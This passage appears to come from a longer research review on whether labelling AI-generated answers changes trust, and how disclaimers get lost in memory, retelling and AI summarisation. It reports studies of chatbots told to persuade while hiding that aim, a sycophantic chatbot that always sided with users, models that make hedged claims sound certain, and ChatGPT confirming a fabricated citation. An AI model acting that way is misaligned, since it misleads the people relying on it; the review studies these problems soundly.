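STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. By November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, far more than in earlier years, so the video requirement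 has evidently not deterred many people.

The video does not show that a paper is correct. An author can clearly explain a flawed proof, and software can confirm a correct proof that no human understands. The video is also not conclusive evidence of understanding, because authors can rehearse a script that a model wrote and viewers cannot interrupt to ask questions. Still, it suits a conference, where people want to learn why a theorem is true as well as that it is.

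The hospital committee mainly needs the right answer about the drugs. An explanation would mostly help it find mistakes and exceptions, and a pharmacist could check for those without the administrator learning any pharmacology. A rule like the lawyers' would require the administrator to get that check before sending the answer, while a rule like STOC's would not allow the administrator to send it at all.

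## Whether hearers trust a labelled claim less

The labelling view leaves readers to decide how far to trust an answer, so it works only if labels affect their trust. Committee members who read "AI-generated, I can't assess this" should be less sure that the drugs are safe than if a pharmacist had sent them the same answer. Researchers have often tested how people react to the "AI-generated" part of that note, with conflicting results.

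### Persuasive messages

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label saying that an expert AI model had generated the message, another saw a label saying that a human policy expert had written it, and a third saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Their views moved by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and by about one point compared with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate participants thought the message was.

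Most participants noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. The AI label was also new information to many of them, because only 31% of the unlabelled group guessed that an AI had written the message. But the label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers had corrected the message's factual errors. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have had more effect. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a difference smaller than about three points.

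*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label. It rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the European Union's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, although 97.8% of them remembered the label afterwards. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

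A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade people of a stated position with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. These participants also argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

One reason for the difference is that 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. They did learn something new from the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot told to support a policy will produce favourable facts whether the policy is good or bad, so those facts are weaker evidence that the policy is good. Knowing only that a machine chose the facts doesn't show how it chose them. However, the researchers disclosed the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy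 together, so they could not tell which of these mattered.

### Headlines

Labels have had more effect on headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half of them written by ChatGPT, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a label saying "false" lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had about the same effect on headlines written by people.

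The second experiment, which included British participants, suggested a reason. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. For them the label had no significant effect. Others read that it meant AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and they rated the headlines lower by about as much as people who had no definition. Readers apparently assume that an unexplained label means a machine did everything. That assumption would be fair for the administrator's email, but it would mislead the committee if the label were on an answer that a pharmacist had checked.

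Other work mostly agrees that labels can reduce belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. It compared communicators, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when someone adds a label to a text.

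Headlines and policy messages may produce different results because a headline gives readers little but the claim, while the policy messages also gave reasons, which readers can weigh without knowing who wrote them. Experiments by Ji and Zhang on texts correcting health misinformation provide some further support for this explanation. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an "AI-written" label made these texts less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

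"Safe at standard doses" is more like a headline, so the administrator's label might make the committee trust the claim somewhat less. The label would probably have less effect if the model had added a page of fluent pharmacology, even though the committee could not judge that page either.

An effect the size of Altay and Gilardi's would also be too small. In the earlier example, a committee that did not know the model's record should have been only 70% sure of the answer. If a pharmacist's word would have made the members 90% sure, the label should lower their belief by 20 points. In Altay and Gilardi's study, the AI label changed headline ratings by less than three points, though the comparison is rough because those ratings are not probabilities.

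### Trusting the sender less

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people also trusted a person less when that person disclosed using AI, mainly because it seemed a less legitimate way to do the work. Trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some.

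People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. This gives the administrator a selfish reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure did, a sender who cared only about reputation would do better to say nothing whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. Curl's reporters were mostly strangers to the maintainers, so they had little to fear from exposure.

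A reader can think less of the sender and still believe the message. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers thought writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. Altay and Gilardi describe a similar result from Toff and Simon, in which readers found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy but no less accurate. The loss of trust was much smaller when the article listed its sources.

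Warnings about the AI itself can have the same limited effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. People who saw a stronger banner, which said the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective. But the stronger banner did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends.

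In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found similar results for factual claims. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics. In the first, some of them then saw ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", which did not significantly change their trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. In both experiments, a longer warning that AI can be biased and invent facts lowered trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article.

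The researchers suggest that participants may not have known enough economics to find the flaws. This could explain why people distrust a source but still accept what it says. Learning that AI makes mistakes gives people a reason to doubt the source, but to reject a particular claim they usually need to see what is wrong with it or have a better answer. Without either, they may keep the only answer they have. Committee members who don't know pharmacology could easily remain just as confident about the drugs, even if they think less of the administrator for using a chatbot.

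### Distrust and calibration

A label can lower belief without helping hearers tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the committee accepts 80% of a model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a label lowers both rates to 60%, it has produced *blanket distrust*. The committee accepts fewer errors but also rejects more correct answers. If the label instead lowered the rates to 75% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, the committee's trust would be better *calibrated*, meaning that it would depend more on whether the answers were right.

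Distrusting every answer can still be an improvement for people who trusted a model too much, especially when wrongly accepting a claim that something is safe is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. But a label that appears on every answer can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it makes them check more carefully and they can recognise an error.

Altay and Gilardi's label lowered ratings about equally for true and false headlines. Longoni and colleagues (2022) had earlier found, in experiments with 4,034 Americans, that people were more likely to reject headlines they thought AI had written, whether the headlines were true or false.

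Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured calibration more directly. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw AI advice that was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell good advice from bad. This ratio is similar to the likelihood ratio, but it measures the reader's choices instead of the model's answers.

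Some participants also saw a reminder to verify the advice. It improved the ratio on the logic questions but not on the jars, perhaps because people can reread an argument and find the mistake in it but cannot count jellybeans hidden behind others. The researchers deliberately left out questions that depend on specialist knowledge, so the experiment did not cover questions like the committee's, which, like the jars, are difficult to check.

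Stronger instructions have not worked reliably either. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. Only one showed a benefit, and overall performance was, if anything, slightly worse.

### Showing the evidence

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI label with a panel showing how many of a text's claims were supported and by which sources. Each of 81 participants rated three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were accurate and others were fluent but made up.

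| What readers saw | False texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The topics could explain why people appeared better at telling true texts from false ones when the texts had an AI label. Without the label, the false texts were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing. With the label, it was the other way round. If readers found the quantum text about one point less believable than the others, that alone would produce the whole change from −0.50 to +1.66.

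The evidence panel's result is harder to dismiss, although it rests on a single false text, about matcha. The researchers also filled in the panel themselves, so it was always right. When they had software score 200 real AI answers in a similar way, the scores identified the false ones barely better than chance. A false claim can appear well supported if it is a popular misconception.

People also respond strongly to labels that rate the claim itself. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw headlines that ChatGPT had rated as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate, and their judgments of accuracy closely followed these ratings. The reliability of such a rating depends on who assigns it. The administrator could not rate the drug answer as accurate or inaccurate, but could truthfully label it unverified.

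### The administrator's note

None of these experiments tested the central case, in which a person passes on an AI's answer and says "I can't check this". The nearest evidence concerns an AI that expresses doubt about its own answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which users relied less on a model's wrong answers when the model began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. A model might express more doubt when it is wrong, which would help users identify errors, but the administrator would express the same doubt whether the answer was right or wrong.

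A colleague's note might still reduce trust more than a banner does, because the colleague wrote it for this particular message and readers have not seen it many times before. It could also increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. This is weak evidence, but the same could happen with a colleague whom the committee already considers honest.

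A proper test would give readers right and wrong answers from a colleague, some with no note, some labelled "AI-generated", and some with the administrator's full note. It would measure belief in the right and wrong answers separately, and should also record whether readers ask a pharmacist. A committee that cannot judge an answer is unlikely to work out whether it is right by thinking harder, so the note would help most if it led someone to ask a pharmacist.

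## Whether the disclaimer survives memory and retelling

Suppose the committee reads the administrator's note, takes it seriously and puts off its decision for a month. By then some members will be working from memory. Others will have heard about the drugs from a colleague or read about them in an AI-written summary. The note can help these people only if they remember or receive it along with the words "safe at standard doses".

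### Remembering the claim but not the source

People often remember a statement but not where they got it. According to the leading theory, the *source monitoring framework*, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from other features of the memory, such as what the page looked like, where they were at the time and how much mental effort they made. If these features are too vague, they fall back on how familiar the statement feels or how easily it comes to mind.

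In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember which ideas and sentences were their own after working with a chatbot. Their 184 participants thought of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether each idea, and each sentence, was their own or came from working with AI.

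Participants correctly identified the source of the idea 92% of the time when they had both come up with it and written the sentence themselves. This fell to 79% when they had used the chatbot for both steps, and to 38% when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. Guessing would have given 50%, so people mostly claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own when they had written the sentence. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and were not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

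A committee member who rewords the model's answer for the minutes is in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because the participants could easily have thought of the ideas themselves, while nobody on the committee would remember working out the pharmacology. A member who has forgotten the source will therefore have to credit somebody else, most likely a pharmacist.

Losing track of a source can also make a claim more persuasive. During the Second World War, researchers found that a US army propaganda film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this delayed increase the *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message because it comes from a doubtful source or carries a disclaimer, but the link between the message and this "discounting cue" fades faster than the message itself. People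 may still be able to name the source if asked, but it no longer comes to mind when they think about the topic.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. In each, people received a persuasive message with a discounting cue (a reason to doubt it), and researchers measured their agreement soon afterwards and again, typically two or three weeks later. Agreement rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so discredited messages did not generally become more persuasive. But agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, so credible sources lost some of their advantage.

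The increase was larger, at about 0.25 standard deviations, when the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about what they read. This is still a small effect. It means that the average person at the later test agreed more strongly than about 60% of people had at first. There was no increase when the cue came before the message. Disclaimers produced a larger sleeper effect than doubtful sources did (0.22 against 0.02), but the disclaimers always came after the message, which may explain part of the difference. In ten of the eleven data sets that reported memory for the cue, fewer than one participant in ten could recall or recognise it at the later test.

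The sleeper effect is probably only a modest danger for the committee. Its members have good reason to think hard about the answer, but they know little pharmacology, and the effect did not clearly appear among people with little or moderate knowledge of the subject. The cues' failure to work fully even at first may matter more. Immediately after reading a message with a discounting cue, people agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had not seen the message.

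Members who have forgotten the note could reread the email, but they may instead come across the claim somewhere else. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, raises the same problem: someone who has seen an article with a warning may later receive it from a friend without one.

### What people leave out

Researchers study retelling with *transmission chains*, in which each person passes on what the previous person told them. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed them with the second person, who then talked to the third. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second passed on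 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end.

After heavy losses in the first retellings, information of any kind had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each further retelling. At that rate, the administrator's note would have about an even chance of surviving three retellings. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a two-line email is much easier to remember than 30 facts about triclosan.

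The slant of the message survived better than the details. Statements about triclosan's harms lasted longer than reassuring ones, and people tended to keep whatever fitted their own view of the risk. Listeners' opinions then moved towards what they had heard. The administrator's "I can't assess this" is not a warning about the drugs, so it may not benefit from the tendency to pass on warnings. Committee members who already want to approve the combination would probably keep "safe" and drop the rest.

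People can also make a source sound better than it was. In four studies with 1,824 participants in total, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020, *It happened to a friend of a friend*) found that people who passed on a rumour often credited it to a well-placed friend of a friend, such as a friend's father in the police for a rumour about a serial killer.

Even professional writers who can consult the original document leave out some of its qualifications. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories about the same research in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article. For example, an article might report that wine drinkers have higher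 cancer rates, while the press release says that wine increases the risk of cancer.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the press release did | News stories that exaggerated, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

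Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' own press releases. The study was observational, so it can't show that the press releases caused the news exaggeration. Journalists and press officers may each be inclined to exaggerate some of the same findings.

Press releases rarely included explicit caveats, such as a reminder that a population study can't prove cause, but news stories were more likely to include one when the press release did. Caveats did not seem to put journalists off. Of the press releases with a caveat about cause, 69% led to at least one news story, compared with 51% of those without, although the numbers were small. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that universities later made fewer exaggerated claims about causes in their press releases.

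### What models leave out

A model may also do the retelling, for instance if a committee member asks for a summary of a long email thread. The comparison of 4,900 AI summaries that Illingworth cited comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They found that three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when prompted for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

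Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent models for a related fault, changing how certain a claim sounds. They asked models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. This judge agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater did. In one case, a radiology report said that a lung disease might explain a feature of a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase said that the disease did.

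The five main models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences when they paraphrased them, and of up to 75% when they rewrote them as news. By the same measure, human writers changed it in 24% of cases in their news stories, though their task was not exactly the same. With radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of only 12% to 38% of sentences. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence sound more certain as to make it sound less certain.

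Repeated paraphrasing sometimes increased the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the originals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences, the share was 20% after one round and 40% after it had paraphrased its own output four more times. With scientific sentences, most of the increase came in the first round.

Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for Haiku, but the two did about equally well on radiology paraphrases, at 27% and 29%. Models released since then may do better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. That may help with overgeneralisation, but when Belem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the models changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly making them sound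 more certain.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word invented news article about a library renovation and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, a fresh copy of the same model. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived, and the city's name always did. Hedges, such as a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, and quotations lasted little longer. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored almost nothing. The instruction to share "the important parts" encouraged cuts, but the model evidently treated hedges as unimportant.

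Another of their experiments used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The model made the tentative texts more confident and the overconfident ones less so. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. With the drug claim, a model might soften "safe" to "generally considered safe", but a doctor who read that would still not know that no pharmacist had checked the answer. Human readers found texts from the end of such chains more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered the facts less well.

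### Three emails

The administrator's email might give the model's answer first and end with "AI-generated, I can't assess this". Two weeks later, a committee member might write to a ward manager from memory, leaving out the disclaimer and calling the chatbot's answer "advice": "We've had advice that the two drugs are safe together at standard doses. I'm copying in pharmacy in case they see a problem."

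The pharmacy is busy and nobody replies. The ward manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the thread and sends the doctors the result: "Pharmacy confirmed that the two drugs are safe together." The summary keeps the claim and the department's name, but it leaves out "at standard doses" and turns a request for objections into an approval. A good model might well avoid this mistake, but a hurried person could also make it by assuming that the pharmacy would have objected if anything were wrong.

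None of the people involved has lied. Relaying the claim has added no evidence for it, yet the doctors will reasonably give it the weight of a pharmacist's opinion. They also have less reason to ask the pharmacy, which seems to have answered already. On the answerability view, this is worse than an anonymous rumour, because the email names a department that appears to stand behind the claim but has never looked at it.

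### Making the note last

The administrator could start by putting the note before the answer, since Kumkale and Albarracín found no sleeper effect when the cue came first. *The continued influence effect and situation models* offers a possible explanation. Readers who learn how credible a source is before they read its information build that knowledge into their understanding of the subject, but those who learn it afterwards store it as a separate memory, and its link to the information fades.

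The administrator could also put the source inside the sentence: "An AI system answered that these drugs are safe together at standard doses, and nobody has checked this." Anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies the source. This should work better than a separate note when people cut and paste, though none of these experiments compared the two. It would give less protection against paraphrasing. In the radiology reports, models often removed words such as "may" even though they were inside the sentence.

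The wording of a disclaimer may also affect whether it survives. Names and figures lasted much longer than hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, so a note that names the model might survive better than one that says only "AI-generated". But including a name could backfire if the note says "not checked by the hospital pharmacy" and a later version keeps the pharmacy but drops the "not". "Ask the pharmacist before using this" seems safer, because even a garbled version might send someone to the pharmacist. Nobody appears to have tested these wordings.

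People who use a model to summarise an email can tell it to preserve the original's level of certainty. When Belem and colleagues gave models this instruction, along with instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported, the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes understated certainty about as often as they overstated it, and someone would still have to compare each summary with the original to catch them.

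*Provenance data* are records of where a text came from and how people or software changed it. Content Credentials, the signed file histories mentioned earlier, are one example. HaLLMark, a writing tool described by Zindulka and colleagues, also produces such data by recording the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Their experiment supports making these records during writing, since people's memories were so unreliable a week later.

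However, these records stay with the file or the tool, so they don't carry over when a committee member retypes the answer in a new email or mentions it in a corridor. A hospital committee may find it more useful to forward or link to the administrator's original email whenever someone passes on the claim. A doctor who wanted to know which pharmacist had confirmed the claim could then open that email and see that none had.

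## Whether repetition adds evidence

Suppose the committee hears "safe at standard doses" from five colleagues before it decides. If all five are forwarding the answer that the administrator got from the model, hearing it from five people is no better evidence than hearing it from one, because nobody has learned anything about the drugs since the model produced it.

### When a second believer counts

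Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when agreement adds evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A short calculation shows that the followers should not be counted as additional reliable sources, even though each one, holding the same opinions as the guru, is exactly as reliable.

Let H be the claim, X the event that one person believes it, and Y the event that a second person does. P(X | H) is the probability that the first person believes the claim if it is true. That person's belief has a likelihood ratio of P(X | H) / P(X | not H). If both people believe the claim, the ratio is P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H), which by the rules of probability equals

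[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The left-hand bracket is the ratio for the first person alone, so the right-hand bracket measures what the second person adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1. Their ratio is also 1, which leaves the combined ratio unchanged.

Like a blind follower, someone who repeats only 80% or 40% of what the first person believes adds no evidence if the percentage is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

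In the drug example, the committee started with even odds that the drugs are safe, and the model's answer had a likelihood ratio of 9, so the odds should be 9 to 1 after the update. If the committee treated the five emails as independent, it would multiply by 9 five times and reach odds of 59,049 to 1. The error comes entirely from counting one answer five times, and can occur even if every email is accurate.

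Suppose one of the five colleagues knows a little pharmacology and sometimes holds back an answer that looks wrong. This colleague forwards 90% of the model's true "safe" answers and 60% of its false ones. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, so this colleague's message raises the odds from 9:1 to 13.5:1, or a probability of 93%, while the other four messages still add no evidence.

According to Goldman, a second believer can be partly independent of the first by reaching the belief without relying on them, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Another way is to start from the first person's reasons, look for objections that person never considered, and agree only after answering them. A pharmacist who tests the model's explanation against what they know is doing this. Their agreement can then count as further evidence, even though the belief began with the model, provided that they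 would probably have noticed a mistake.

### What the note does to the count

In the administrator's note, "I can't assess this" shows that the sender is a non-discriminating reflector, whose agreement adds no evidence, and "AI-generated" is a sign that several messages may have a single origin. If all five emails included the full note and named the same model and conversation, the committee could see that it had only one answer. Without the note, the emails would look like agreement among five colleagues.

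Labeling the emails only as "AI-generated" partly solves this problem, because five such emails could contain one answer that people forwarded, five answers from the same model, or answers from five different models. Goldman discusses the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may treat one expert's opinion as independent of another's unless they have evidence to the contrary. The committee could then count the emails separately by default. Goldman rejects this approach because people who work in the same field very often influence one another or learn from the same third party. His caution seems even more appropriate for colleagues in one hospital who forward identical words.

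Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, people's choice of whom to follow could be evidence that the source is reliable. In an earlier example, the committee thought it equally likely that the model was right 90% of the time and that it did no better than a coin toss, which gave its answer a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Suppose an experienced pharmacist relies on the model without checking this particular answer, and pharmacists are four times as likely to rely on a good model as on a useless one. The pharmacist's reliance raises the chance that the model is good from 50% to 80%. The model's expected accuracy rises to 82%, and the ratio doubles to about 4.6.

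This is consistent with the calculation above, where the committee already knew how reliable the model was. The five forwarded emails still count for little, because colleagues who cannot judge the answers are poorly placed to judge the model.

### Information cascades

Copying can also hide information that people have. Two 1992 papers explain how: *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In an *information cascade*, people choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why.

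Suppose a claim starts out equally likely to be true or false. Each person must guess which it is and has a private clue that is right two times in three.

1. The first person has only their own clue and follows it. Everyone else can work out what the clue was.
2. The second person follows their own clue too. (If it conflicts with the first guess, the evidence is evenly balanced, and here people break ties by trusting their own clue.)
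3. If the first two people both guessed "true", the third person has odds of 4 to 1 in favour. A contrary clue would reduce these only to 2 to 1, so the third person guesses "true" regardless.
4. The third guess therefore tells the fourth person nothing, and the fourth person faces the same choice as the third. So does everyone after that.

Even if a hundred people agreed at this point, their agreement would support the claim by only 4 to 1. One cascade in five would settle on the wrong answer, although pooling the hundred clues would almost certainly have identified the right one.

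Anderson and Holt tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each student privately saw one ball drawn from an urn, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed which of two urns was in use. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

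Forwarding an AI answer differs from this model in two ways. In a cascade, later people have clues of their own and reasonably ignore them, so the group loses information. The administrator's colleagues have no clues about the drugs, so everyone from the second person on adds nothing to the one piece of evidence the chain started with. People in the model also know how the others reached their choices, so they can see that the agreement rests on very little evidence, and a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it. A colleague who receives the answer without the note doesn't know how little evidence is behind it.

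But the forwarded answer could start a true cascade inside the committee. Suppose a nurse on the committee once saw a patient react badly to this combination. After five colleagues have apparently endorsed the answer, she may reasonably conclude that something else caused the reaction and say nothing. The committee would then lose the only information about the drugs that did not come from the model. It could reduce this risk by asking members what they know before circulating the model's answer.

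### Why a repeated claim seems truer

Even people who know that repetition adds no evidence may feel more confident in a claim after hearing it several times. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of the statements that appeared in every session rose each time, whether the statements were true or false, but ratings of new statements did not. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth.

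A label does not reliably stop repetition from making a claim more believable. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018) that seeing a false headline once made people more likely to believe it later, even if it had carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. The administrator's note could therefore make a committee member's first judgment more cautious without stopping the claim from becoming more familiar. The effect is usually modest and would not turn 90% into near certainty, but double counting can. A member who feels surer after the fifth email may mistake that feeling for a good reason to double count.

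### Whether people notice copying

One objection is that people already discount a rumour repeated by five friends, because they know the friends have probably heard it from one another. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum provide some support for this in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (2018). In three experiments, they compared people's judgments with an ideal reasoner's and found that people took into account whether informants had shared information or learned it separately.

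Experiments on cascades also show that people can resist following others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. On average, participants went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although they would have earned more by doing so whenever it was more likely wrong than right. This stubbornness allows some private information to keep reaching others. It would not protect a committee whose members have no information of their own about the drugs.

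In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several reports that agreed. Some people read reports from separate original sources, while others read reports that all came from one. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that agreement between separate sources was more believable. People seem to understand the principle but fail to apply it unless the shared source is obvious.

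### Authority built from citations

Scientists have better tools than a hospital committee for tracing claims, but they still count repetitions of a claim as evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations among all English-language papers in PubMed that addressed one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

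Greenberg found that authors tended to cite papers that supported the belief and pass over those that weakened it. Many papers that repeated the belief had no data on it, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Similar distortions appeared in applications for public research grants. Greenberg describes the result as an information cascade. In Goldman's terms, a paper that cites the belief without testing it is close to a non-discriminating reflector. Selective citation is worse because it also hides evidence against the belief.

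A fictitious source can gain authority in the same way. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes a made-up article on scientific writing, attributed to a nonexistent journal, that other publications had cited almost 400 times. Chatbots have since made such references much easier to produce. Williamson's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) describes a submission to a journal he was editing that cited him for "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had never written. A search then turned up the same title with a second author and a different journal.

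Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found that Google Scholar credited that title with 43 citations. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so a paper that nobody wrote can acquire a record and a citation count. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that the first mistake may have been human, though these papers came from poor-quality sources and their dates could be wrong. Tay cites earlier research estimating that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

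Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from another journal, which had cited the fictitious work. The model had found a copy of the error through web search and treated it as confirmation. The same could happen with the drug claim if the hospital published minutes stating that the two drugs are safe together. A model that searched the web could then cite the hospital to support an answer that originally came from a model.

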